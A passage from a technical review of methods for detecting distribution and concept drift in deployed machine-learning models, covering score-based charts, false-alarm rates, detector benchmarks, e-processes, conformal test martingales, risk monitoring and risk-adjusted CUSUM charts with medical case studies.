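An observation's score shows how the model's parameters would have to change to fit that observation better. Fitting a model by maximum likelihood makes the scores on its training data average exactly zero. On new data, they should still average about zero until the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. In 2023, Zhang, Bui and Apley proposed plotting the scores on a multivariate exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart. Wu and Apley later developed bootstrapped limits for this chart.

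A small example shows the advantage of tracking the score instead of errors. Let y = θx plus noise, where x and the noise are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose θ rises from 1 to 1.2 after the model is fitted. The model's average error stays at zero because it predicts too low for positive x and too high for negative x. Its mean squared error rises only from 1 to 1.04, a shift of 0.028 standard deviations. The average score, x(y − θx) with θ kept at 1, rises from 0 to 0.2, a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations. Since evidence grows with the square of the shift, each observation's score gives about 50 times as much evidence of the change as its squared error.

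Researchers disagree about how much such hidden changes matter. Ross and colleagues considered concept drift that leaves the error rate unchanged to be very rare and not worth detecting. Wu and Apley treat missing such drift as a main failing of error-based detectors. They report that the score-based chart was more powerful than DDM and EDDM in tests by Zhang, Bui and Apley. Apley co-wrote both papers. Even if a system's error rate hasn't changed since its evaluation, its errors may have moved from one group of patients to another, which can be a serious problem.

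Franck and colleagues consider the score-based method less practical for networks with thousands of parameters that have no clear meaning. The method also has difficulty when a model only approximates the true relation, because the model's scores then average zero over the training inputs as a whole but not for each kind of input. Input drift alone can therefore move the average.

### Repeated tests and large samples

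A team may test each day's inputs and raise an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05. When nothing has changed, each test has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm. If the daily tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79 percent within 30 days and almost 100 percent within a year. The rule's ARL0, the average time until a false alarm, is 20 days. To reach the conventional 370, the team would need a p-value threshold of 0.0027.

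Testing after every observation makes false alarms more likely. KSWIN, which tests this way, raised a false alarm in 97 percent of the streams of 2,500 stable observations in Farran's simulation. The tests also share data, so if a team compares every batch with one small reference sample that happens to be unusual, false alarms can continue for months.

Very large samples cause a different problem, because a p-value measures the evidence that two distributions differ at all, not how much they differ. With a million values in each sample, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov limit is 0.0019, and a shift of 0.005 standard deviations is enough to reach it. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, the test would usually signal when the average patient was five weeks older. The alarm would be correct but seldom worth investigating.

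PSI avoids this problem because its threshold is based on the size of the change, but it often raises false alarms on small batches. With ten bins and 50 new values, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew 30 daily batches from an unchanged data set with 14 features and used the usual threshold of 0.2. PSI raised alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50, on about 12 days with batches of 150 and on fewer than two with batches of 200. A team can combine the two approaches by raising an alarm only when the p-value is small and the change is large enough to matter.

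### Labels, retraining and thresholds

Drift detectors and control charts have separate literatures but are fairly easy to combine. MMD or a classifier's accuracy reduces a day's images to one number, which a team can plot on a CUSUM chart with limits set for a chosen ARL0. The practical differences are mostly in what the detectors need and what happens after an alarm.

Research on error-based detectors usually assumes that the correct label arrives immediately after each prediction. Oda measured the effect of late labels. A monitor that detected concept drift after 1,300 observations with immediate labels took 2,300 when labels arrived 1,000 observations late and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 late. Late labels did not slow the detection of input drift, because that part of the monitor needs no labels.

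In a factory, an alarm starts a search for the cause. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) observes that research on drift detectors instead assumes that an alarm triggers retraining. In Oda's simulations, retraining worked well when the relation between inputs and answers had changed, raising accuracy from 60 to 86 percent in one test and from 87 to 92 percent in another. When only the inputs had changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Automatic retraining also creates a problem for a regulated system, because the original evaluation describes a model that is no longer in use.

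How a system responds to drift can matter more than which detector it uses. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) replaced its own detector with a Page-Hinkley test, set to raise no more false alarms than the original. The results barely changed, and the paper attributes most of the system's improvement to how it adapts after an alarm.

Thresholds are the weakest part of many drift detectors. With default settings, four of the seven detectors in Farran's simulation raised a false alarm in more than 90 percent of stable streams. Page-Hinkley did so in 99.6 percent and DDM in 9.2 percent. The same setting can also produce very different false alarm rates with different models. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran DDM on one simulated stream with several models. False alarms were on average 238,456 observations apart with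 a simple probabilistic classifier, but 1,408 apart with a decision tree that kept learning from the stream.

### Comparisons at equal false-alarm rates

A fair comparison would set all detectors to the same false-alarm rate and then measure how long each takes to detect drift. No large benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to do this for the standard detectors. Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors on 16 data sets, but used default settings.

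Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, inserted artificial changes into seven real data sets and tested 14 detectors. For each detector, they chose the settings with the best F1 score on six data sets, then tested it on the seventh. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes detected, and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows average scores for sudden changes.

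| Detector | Input features rearranged | One class relabelled as another | One class becomes rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD, applied to inputs | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SEED | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| STEPD | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| ADWIN | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| CUSUM | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| DDM | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| EWMA | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The detector that used only inputs was almost perfect when features swapped places, but useless when only the labels changed. SEED and STEPD, which compare recent errors with earlier ones, were the most consistent. Most scores were low, however, and a detector with a high detection rate could still be very unreliable. For example, the GMA detector caught nearly every change, but more than nine in ten of its alarms were false.

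Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that Page-Hinkley and EWMA have "fundamental limitations". Page-Hinkley's poor results are more likely due to the settings they tried, since their CUSUM detector is nearly the same test and did better. Their version of Page-Hinkley has a forgetting factor, which in common software shrinks the running sum at every step. With a factor of 0.995, a rise of 10 percentage points in the error rate raises the average sum to at most 0.1 / (1 − 0.995), or 20, but the lowest threshold they tried was 30. Of the six factors they tried, only 0.999 would let the average sum pass 30 after such a rise.

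Oda's study comes closest to a comparison at equal false-alarm rates. Oda tuned each standard detector on stable streams to avoid false alarms, then tested it on new streams, ten of each kind. DDM and EDDM raised false alarms at every setting. Page-Hinkley avoided them only with a threshold so high that it missed every change in one of the two concept-drift tests, and ADWIN missed 60 percent of the changes in that test. Oda's monitor uses two classifiers to separate changes in P(X) from changes in P(Y|X). It raised no false alarms in 40 runs and detected every change after a delay of 500 to 1,650 observations.

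These results are weak evidence for ranking the detectors. Oda designed both the benchmark and the winning method, and even with no false alarms in 40 runs, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9 percent per run. For detection without labels, *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) compared methods at similar false-positive rates and found a version of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test hard to beat when the averages of all features shifted.

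### What practitioners use

Teams in industry rely mostly on simple statistics. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banks, online retailers and technology companies. Participants in six groups tracked summaries of their models' predictions, such as the share that were positive. Participants in five groups tracked summaries of the inputs, such as the share of missing values, and participants in four tracked real outcomes, such as sales. One participant said it was hard to trace a change in a business measure to a change in the model.

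Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry publications in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. They explain that inputs and predictions are popular to monitor because correct answers are often unavailable while a system is in use, so teams treat changes in inputs and predictions as substitutes for measured performance.

Few publications show that monitoring works in practice. The 2026 review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* covers 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 included no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluated the method or tool on a live system.

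The table compares the methods in this section. "Per test" means that the setting limits the chance of a false alarm in one test, not over time.

| Method | Signal | Labels needed | Drift found | What the false-alarm setting promises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | Error rate since the start | Yes | Concept drift that raises errors | No stated rate | Slower as the history grows |
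| EDDM | Gaps between errors | Yes | Gradual rises in errors | No stated rate | Very frequent false alarms |
| Page-Hinkley | Running sum of errors | Yes | Lasting rises in errors | An ARL0, if the team sets limits from its own data | Defaults ignore the data's variation |
| ADWIN | Older and newer errors in a window | Yes | Changes in the error rate | At most δ per check | Discards the original baseline |
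| EWMA chart | Weighted recent errors | Yes | Lasting rises in errors | A chosen ARL0 | Needs newly simulated limits |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | One feature or score | No | Input drift in that feature | Per test | Flags trivial changes in large samples |
| PSI | Shares of values in bins | No | Input drift in one feature | No stated rate; sets a size of change | False alarms in small batches |
| MMD | Similarity between inputs | No | Input drift, including in correlations | Per test | Depends on the kernel |
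| Old-versus-new classifier | Accuracy at telling them apart | No | Any input drift it can learn | Per test | May learn irrelevant differences |
| Black-box shift detection | Predicted classes | For old data only | Label shift | Per test | Wrong estimates under other drift |
| Score-based chart | Gradient of the log-likelihood | Yes | Concept drift, even with steady errors | A chosen false-alarm rate per point | Unsuitable for tree-based models |

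## Sequential tests that stay valid under continuous checking

Repeated significance tests eventually raise a false alarm, but some newer tests limit the chance of a false alarm over a system's whole life, however often the team checks. These newer tests use an e-process, a running measure of evidence against the claim that nothing has changed.

### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

An e-process is like the wealth of a bettor who starts with $1 and, before each input, bets that something has changed. While nothing has changed, the bets are fair at best, so the wealth cannot grow on average. If the wealth becomes large, that is evidence of a change.

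Suppose a monitor normally flags 1 percent of inputs as unfamiliar, and the bettor suspects that the rate has risen to 4 percent. The bettor can multiply the wealth by the likelihood ratio of each result, which is 0.04/0.01 = 4 for a flagged input and 0.96/0.99, or about 0.97, for any other. At the normal rate, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × (0.96 / 0.99) = 1

Ville's inequality, published by Jean Ville in 1939, turns this into a limit on false alarms. If nothing has changed, then

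P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For a 5 percent limit on false alarms, the alarm threshold is $20, because fair bets cannot raise the average wealth of a large group of bettors. Each bettor starts with $1 and stops on reaching $20. If more than 5 percent of them got there, their money alone would bring the group's average above 0.05 × $20 = $1.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a more general bet. Let z be any loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a flagged input and 0 for any other, and let ε be the highest acceptable average. The wealth W changes by

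Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ · [1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε)]

The stake λₜ may depend only on past results and must be small enough to keep the wealth from going negative. The bet in the example uses ε = 0.01 and λ = 3.03. Ville's inequality holds as long as the expected loss at each step, given everything seen so far, is at most ε, so the inputs don't have to be independent or come from one distribution.

If the distributions before and after the change are known, the likelihood ratio is the bet whose logarithm grows fastest on average after the change, as Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) explain in *E-valuator*. If a team has to estimate the ratio, the bets may no longer be fair, and 1/α is no longer a safe threshold. E-valuator, which stops AI agents whose work is going wrong, therefore sets its threshold from past successful runs. It needs at least 59 such runs to keep false alarms below 5 percent with 95 percent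 confidence.

### Two kinds of false-alarm guarantee

Ville's inequality limits the probability that a false alarm ever happens, whereas ARL0 sets only the average wait for one.

The stricter guarantee makes sense when an alarm leads to a costly or hard-to-reverse action, such as withdrawing a medical device, or when a team has to defend its evidence to a regulator. ARL0 suits routine monitoring, where the team inspects the system after an alarm and then restarts the chart. A team that restarts an e-process after each false alarm accepts another 5 percent risk of a false alarm with every restart.

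The stricter guarantee also slows detection. In the example, once the rate has risen to 4 percent, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.04 ln 4 + 0.96 ln(0.96/0.99) ≈ 0.026

per input. Growing from $1 to $20 requires an increase of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 116 inputs if the change comes at the start.

Before the change, the logarithm of a bettor's wealth falls by about 0.017 per input. The average wealth stays at $1 only because a few lucky bettors hold nearly all the money. After 1,000 normal inputs, a typical bettor has less than a ten-millionth of a dollar. Winning back that loss takes about 640 inputs, which brings the total delay to about 756.

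### Starting new bets

The bettor can avoid most of this loss by dividing the initial $1 among bets that start at different times. Farran's monitor, PITMonitor, gives the bet that starts at input τ a share of 1/[τ(τ + 1)]. These shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies, but later bets start with less money. The bet that starts after 1,000 normal inputs has about a millionth of a dollar and must grow about 20-million-fold to reach $20.

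Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give the bettor a new dollar at every input instead. Let Lₙ be the multiplier for input n, which is 4 or 0.97 in the example. Their two main versions are

Sum of all bets: Mₙ = Lₙ · (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

Largest single bet: Mₙ = Lₙ · max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

The sum of the bets is a form of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, a 1960s relative of CUSUM. The logarithm of the largest bet is a CUSUM chart, and the term max(Mₙ₋₁, 1) corresponds to the chart's reset at zero. Losses from before the change no longer accumulate, because a new bet is always available.

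These e-detectors guarantee a minimum ARL0 but don't limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Since the bettor receives $1 per input and cannot profit on average while nothing has changed, the sum takes at least 1/α inputs on average to reach 1/α. A threshold of 10,000 therefore guarantees an ARL0 of at least 10,000 inputs, while a threshold of 20 guarantees only 20.

The table gives approximate delays for the rise from 1 to 4 percent. The first two methods have at most a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the e-detector has an ARL0 of at least 10,000.

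| Normal inputs before the change | One bet from launch | PITMonitor's shares | CUSUM e-detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 116 | 142 | 355 |
| 1,000 | 756 | 649 | 355 |
| 10,000 | 6,500 | 827 | 355 |
| 100,000 | 64,000 | 1,004 | 355 |

The single bet is useful only for detecting a change soon after launch. With the divided dollar, the detection delay grows only logarithmically with the time before the change. Shin and colleagues describe this growth as the usual drawback of limiting the chance of any false alarm.

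The e-detector's guarantee is also conservative. If the inputs are independent and the normal rate is exactly 1 percent, the CUSUM version with a threshold of 10,000 has an ARL0 of more than half a million. A threshold of about 170 would still give an ARL0 of at least 10,000 and would cut the delay to about 200 inputs. But a team can choose the lower threshold only if it trusts those assumptions.

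Shin and colleagues demonstrated an e-detector on the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning and losing margins in basketball games from 2010 to 2018, which are hard to model. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average margin was at most −1 before any change. They set the ARL0 to at least 1,000 games, which is more than ten regular seasons. The detector signaled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James rejoined the team.

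### Conformal test martingales

The flagged-input bet requires a known normal rate. A conformal test martingale avoids this by comparing each new observation with earlier ones. It gives every observation a score for strangeness, such as the size of the model's error, then computes a conformal p-value:

p = share of scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new one

Data are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely, as with independent draws from one distribution. If the data are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A run of small p-values means that recent observations are stranger than earlier ones.

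The bettor then bets on the p-values. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1 to bet on small p-values, 1 to bet on large ones and 0 to make no bet. Each multiplier averages 1 when p is evenly spread, so Ville's inequality applies. No bet can raise the wealth by more than half, so reaching a threshold of 100 takes at least 12 observations, however extreme the change.

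The signal fades as changed observations accumulate, because the ranking includes recent data. PITMonitor, which ranks where each outcome falls in the model's predicted distribution, has the same weakness. Farran also shows that a long normal history can slow PITMonitor's detection, because its bets have adapted to the old pattern of p-values. A monitor that ranks only live data cannot detect a change that was present from the first input.

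Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tested conformal martingales in a simulation of label shift. After 100 normal observations, many of the martingales missed a sudden shift that cut accuracy by more than 10 percent. They were reliable only when the drift was fast. When it was slow, they behaved much the same whether or not it did serious harm.

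### WATCH and mild input drift

WATCH is designed to ignore input drift that the system can adapt to. It trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, uses the classifier's output to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become, and weights the scores in the ranking by those estimates. For example, if young patients become twice as common, the scores of earlier young patients count twice as much relative to those of other earlier patients.

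A second, unweighted martingale looks only at the inputs and decides when the weighting should begin. Together, the two martingales suggest a cause:

| Inputs-only martingale | Weighted martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Mild input drift |
| High | High | Severe input drift |
| Low | High | Concept drift |

The diagnosis can be wrong when several things change at once. Mild input drift combined with concept drift would raise both martingales and look like severe input drift.

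Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on data from a US survey of medical spending, changing the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 observations. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90 percent of the time, as intended. The ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH did not.

They also brightened some of the photographs sent to an image classifier. With slight brightening and more than half the images unaltered, only the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. With moderate brightening and 40 percent unaltered, WATCH's evidence rose but stayed below the threshold. WATCH raised an alarm when the brightening was severe and only 30 percent were unaltered.

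The inputs can therefore leave the evaluated envelope without WATCH raising an alarm. A team that needs to detect this should watch the inputs-only martingale. The false-alarm guarantee also assumes that the estimated weights are correct, so WATCH can raise an alarm about harmless drift if the classifier estimates them badly.

Early versions of the WATCH paper wrongly stated that the weighted p-values are always independent when the weights are correct. Prinster and colleagues found the error while using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to review the theory. They corrected it by adding the condition that each observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. The input drift that WATCH is designed for meets this condition, so the correction does not affect the experiments.

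### Testing whether risk has risen too far

Podkopaev and Ramdas test performance directly. They define risk as a model's average loss, such as its error rate, and ask whether the risk on live data exceeds the risk on evaluation data by more than a tolerated amount. Their method has three steps:

1. Use labelled evaluation data to compute an upper confidence bound, U, on the original risk.
2. After each new labelled result, compute a lower confidence bound, Lₜ, on the live risk. This bound has to hold at all times at once.
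3. Raise an alarm when Lₜ > U + tolerance.

If each bound has at most a 2.5 percent chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent. The loss must have a fixed maximum, and live observations must be independent, but their distribution can keep changing. Labels can arrive late and need not cover every input.

Uncertainty about the original risk makes the test less sensitive. In the paper's simulation, with 1,000 evaluation examples, the upper bound on the original error rate (U) was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm was raised only once the lower bound on the live error rate was about 7.5 points above the original measurement.

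Podkopaev and Ramdas then tried a tolerance of 10 points on a network that reads handwritten digits. They altered the images with blur, zigzag lines or a shift in position. Only the shift consistently raised an alarm, although a person might think it the least harmful of the three. They also tested a model on photographs with three levels of artificial fog, tracking how often its set of candidate labels omitted the correct one. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the thickest fog consistently raised an alarm.

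When the distribution keeps changing, the test uses the average risk since launch, which can hide a late failure. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10 percent for 10,000 inputs, then 20 percent. With a tolerance of 5 points, the limit is 15 percent, and the average since launch does not exceed it until after another 10,000 inputs. Starting a new test at every input avoids this, but the guarantee is then on the average number of inputs before a false alarm (ARL0). For a related change detector, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay is shorter when the risk rises more.

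Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests on three data sets with concept drift. They set the tolerance to zero and gave both methods the same false-alarm limits. The table shows the average number of observations before an alarm.

| Data | WATCH, 1% chance of any false alarm | Risk test, same limit | WATCH, ARL0 of 20,000 | Risk test, same ARL0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
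| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the stricter guarantee, WATCH detected concept drift more than three times as fast as the other method. With an ARL0 of 20,000, the two were about equally fast on two of the data sets. Ordinary conformal martingales were as fast as WATCH throughout, so WATCH's weighting reduced unnecessary alarms without slowing detection.

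### Fewer labels and changing models

Timans and colleagues test whether risk exceeds a fixed level at any step, instead of on average since launch. They run a separate betting-based test for each possible setting of a model's decision threshold and discard settings that appear too risky. The false-alarm limit applies to each setting separately, so it doesn't cover a team that keeps switching to whichever setting currently looks best.

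Labels are often the main expense. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number needed by letting another model label most of the data. In its simplest form, their estimate is

risk = average loss with synthetic labels + (average true loss − average synthetic loss on the labelled data)

The term in brackets corrects the bias of the synthetic labels, so the false-alarm limit holds even if those labels are poor. At each step in the experiments, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled examples. When Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to images, the true risk crossed its limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method did so at about step 800. A method that used no labels never raised an alarm.

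In a test on a language model that answered increasingly hard questions, the risk crossed its limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with synthetic labels and about step 530 without them, so the labels shortened the delay by only 12 to 20 percent. The delays were long even though the experiments generally allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm.

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) addresses systems whose operators keep replacing the model. Its monitor covers a service that answers questions from retrieved documents and returns a set of possible answers. The monitor tests by betting whether the set omits the correct answer more often than a certified limit allows. The operator chooses each new model first, then calibrates it on fresh labelled questions. The same bet continues across all updates, and the total false-alarm limit also covers the chance that a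 certificate is wrong.

In a test with a 5 percent limit, Dubey and Huo replayed recorded scores from a language model. The monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with harmful changes, and in none of the 222 runs with harmless changes or no changes. But the certified limit can be loose. In one example with 100 calibration questions and a target of 10 percent omissions, the limit was 17.5 percent, so the monitor would not be expected to detect a rise in omissions to 16 percent.

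An e-process can also monitor an AI model that grades other models' answers. In *Who Drifted* (2026), an e-process raised false alarms on 3 percent of unchanged streams, while a conventional test applied repeatedly raised them on 67 to 75 percent.

### Seasonal and dependent data

Many ordinary data streams are not exchangeable. If a hospital sees more chest infections every winter, the order of its data matters, and a conformal martingale may raise an alarm each year. The alarm is mathematically correct because the distribution has changed, but staff would probably treat it as a false alarm.

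Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that exchangeability is hard to justify for deployed language models because users adapt their prompts to earlier answers, retrieval sources change, and tools create feedback loops. Xie recommends monitoring methods designed for dependent data.

A bet against a fixed limit can allow for seasonal variation if the limit is high enough for the season with the highest normal rate, but this slows detection. Suppose the normal share of flagged inputs varies between 0.5 and 2 percent over the year, so the bettor must use a reference rate of 2 percent instead of 1 percent. After a rise to 4 percent, each input then adds only about 0.008 to the logarithm of the wealth, and the delay from a fresh start grows from 116 inputs to about 380.

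## Whether a change in inputs means worse performance

A system's inputs and its performance can change together or separately, which gives four possible situations.

| | Performance holds | Performance drops |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs unchanged | Normal operation | Concept drift, such as a new guideline that changes how the same patients fare |
| Inputs changed | Harmless drift, such as more patients of a kind the system handles well | Harmful drift, such as children's X-rays sent to a program for adults |

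An input monitor cannot distinguish between these situations, so a team has to measure or estimate performance. The result can depend on the metric, since a system's performance may hold steady on one metric and decline on another.

### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a real change in inputs using 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, between 2016 and 2020. A neural network fine-tuned on 10,000 X-rays from early 2016 was used to detect 14 findings. From March 2020, hazy patches in both lungs, previously uncommon, appeared much more often, and patients with other illnesses came in less often.

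The researchers' drift detector signaled the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, with some delay, but the network's AUROC, averaged over the findings, stayed nearly flat. The detector combined 512 numbers from an autoencoder with the network's own 14 outputs, which black-box shift detection also uses. It then used a maximum mean discrepancy test to compare 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between the periods.

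Kore and colleagues also created artificial changes by replacing part of a random sample with patients from a single group. With samples of 4,000 images, the detector detected the change when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5 percent of the sample, but the threshold was 30 percent for patients over 65 and 40 percent for men. The researchers could not explain the difference between the age groups. With samples of 500, the detector missed the extra men even when they replaced 50 percent of the sample, which raises their share to 75 percent if half the patients are normally men. The COVID-19 comparisons also used only 500 images each, so the pandemic must have altered the images far more than these changes in the sex ratio did.

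Kore and colleagues conclude that the detector found something that average performance did not show. AUROC could plausibly have missed a problem, for three reasons. The program that extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports dates from 2019, so COVID-19 was not among its labels. AUROC depends only on how the network ranks the images, so it need not change when a finding becomes more common. Averaging over 14 findings can also hide a decline in one of them. In one artificial test that changed the mix of hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3 percent, while scores for individual findings were more sensitive.

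But the same results could also mean that the detector raised an alarm about a change that did no measured harm. The study does not show that the network missed more disease or that any patient came to harm. A hospital that switched the network off in response might have lost a tool that still worked. The alarm would have justified labelling some X-rays from the pandemic to check the network's performance, especially if the hospital used it to declare patients healthy, but not withdrawing the network without that check.

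### A national risk score

The US Veterans Health Administration uses the Care Assessment Needs score to rank more than 5 million veterans by their risk of entering hospital or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with the hospital admissions and deaths that followed, using 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. The table shows results for the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, whom several offices treat as high-risk. Sensitivity and accuracy are calculated from the paper's counts.

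| Measure | 2016 scores | 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Sensitivity (share of outcomes flagged in advance) | 48% | 48% |
| Precision (share of flagged veterans with the outcome) | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| False-positive rate | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Share of all veterans with the outcome | 3.8% | 3.0% |

A team tracking accuracy would have seen no change. AUROC was also stable, but precision fell by more than a fifth and the predicted risks became unreliable for the highest-risk veterans. The rise in the false-positive rate corresponds to 18,288 more false positives than the roughly 456,000 at the start.

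Kolla and colleagues link the decline both to the rarer outcome and to shifts in 19 inputs, mostly concerning visits, hospital stays and laboratory tests. The outcome explains nearly all of the fall in precision. Because the score always flags a tenth of veterans,

precision = sensitivity × share with the outcome / 0.10

Combining the 2016 sensitivity with the 2020 outcome rate gives a precision of 14.4 percent, almost exactly what the researchers found. The score still ranked veterans about as well as before, but fewer of them were hospitalized or died during the pandemic. This is also consistent with the study's finding that retraining the model without the shifted inputs did not reduce the drift.

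The fall in precision still affected decisions. One quality measure tracks the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care, which relieves the symptoms of serious illness. Between 2018 and 2020, the share of false positives among the high-risk veterans who received this care rose from 61 to 69 percent. The measure stayed between 2.6 and 2.9 percent, so anyone watching it would have seen little sign that the group of patients had changed.

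### Adjusting for harder cases

The most direct performance chart is a CUSUM of the error rate, like the one Prathapan and colleagues used for a mammography program's specificity. But an error rate can rise only because the cases have become harder. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) solved this problem for surgeons in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* by adjusting each score on the chart for the patient's risk.

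Let p be the expected probability that a patient dies, given what doctors know before the operation, and let y be 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. The odds of death are p/(1 − p). The chart looks for a change that multiplies these odds by R, which would make the probability of death

q = Rp / (1 − p + Rp)

The chart adds the logarithm of how much more likely the outcome is under q than under p:

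If the patient dies: ln(q/p) = ln R − ln(1 − p + Rp)

If the patient survives: ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] = −ln(1 − p + Rp)

A single formula covers both outcomes, and the running sum resets at zero like any other CUSUM:

Wₜ = yₜ ln R − ln(1 − pₜ + Rpₜ)

Xₜ = max(0, Xₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

An unexpected death adds more to the sum than an expected one. With R = 2, the death of a patient with a 2.5 percent risk adds 0.67, while survival subtracts 0.024. For a patient with a 54 percent risk, death adds 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43.

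Steiner and colleagues tested the chart on 6,994 heart operations at a British centre. They estimated each patient's risk from a standard score, s, for the patient's condition before surgery:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = −3.68 + 0.077s

The paper prints the slope as 0.77, but its risk estimates, which ranged from 2.5 to 86 percent, agree with the value of 0.0768 given in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*.

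The trainee surgeons' patients had a death rate of 2.5 percent, compared with 6.6 percent overall, and an unadjusted chart signaled that the trainees were unusually good. A chart adjusted for patients' risk raised no alarm, because the trainees had operated on easier cases. An unadjusted chart also wrongly suggested that one experienced surgeon was performing badly. With limits that gave a false alarm every 9,600 patients on average, the adjusted chart would detect a doubling of the odds of death after about 215 patients. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) of actual minus expected deaths, with the same average interval between false alarms, would take 485.

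The reset at zero also keeps good results from building up credit that can hide a later decline. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compared the risk-adjusted chart with a popular display that sums expected minus actual deaths without resetting. They simulated 93 operations with a 10 percent death rate, followed by six deaths in a row. At the 100th patient, the risk-adjusted chart was above its limit in every simulation, while the display had crossed its limit in only 32 percent.

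For an AI system, p can be the error rate that developers measured for each kind of case. Suppose an X-ray program makes errors on 5 percent of adults' images and 20 percent of children's. If the share of children rises from 5 to 50 percent, the overall error rate rises from 5.75 to 12.5 percent. A risk-adjusted chart would stay in control, because the program performs as expected on each group. That helps an engineer rule out a fault in the program, but the chart doesn't show that patients face more errors overall, so a hospital should also plot the unadjusted rate and compare it with the rate it considers acceptable.

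### Charting calibration

Many programs give a probability instead of a yes or no. Their predictions are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted, so that 80 percent of the images given an 80 percent chance of containing a vehicle do contain one. Franck and colleagues extended the risk-adjusted CUSUM to detect when a program loses calibration. They describe a loss of calibration with two numbers, δ and γ, which change a prediction p to

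g = δpᵞ / [δpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ]

If δ is above 1, events are more common than predicted. If γ is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, with values too close to 0 and 1. When both equal 1, g is the same as p. The chart adds

W = y ln(g/p) + (1 − y) ln[(1 − g)/(1 − p)]

With γ = 1, this is the risk-adjusted CUSUM with R = δ.

The normal range of the sum depends on the program's predictions, so a computer recalculates the limit at each step. It draws thousands of random outcomes from the predicted probabilities and uses each one to update a separate simulated sum. The limit is then set so that a chosen small fraction of these sums exceed it. The simulation drops the sums above the limit and continues with the rest, which keeps the false-alarm rate constant over time.

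In simulations with a target of one false alarm per 200 time points, the chart averaged one every 205 to 234. After a loss of calibration that doubled or halved the calibration parameter δ or γ, the chart took 28 to 43 time points to raise an alarm when each time point had one prediction, and 14 to 31 when each had several. In every case, the researchers had tuned the chart to the change that actually occurred.

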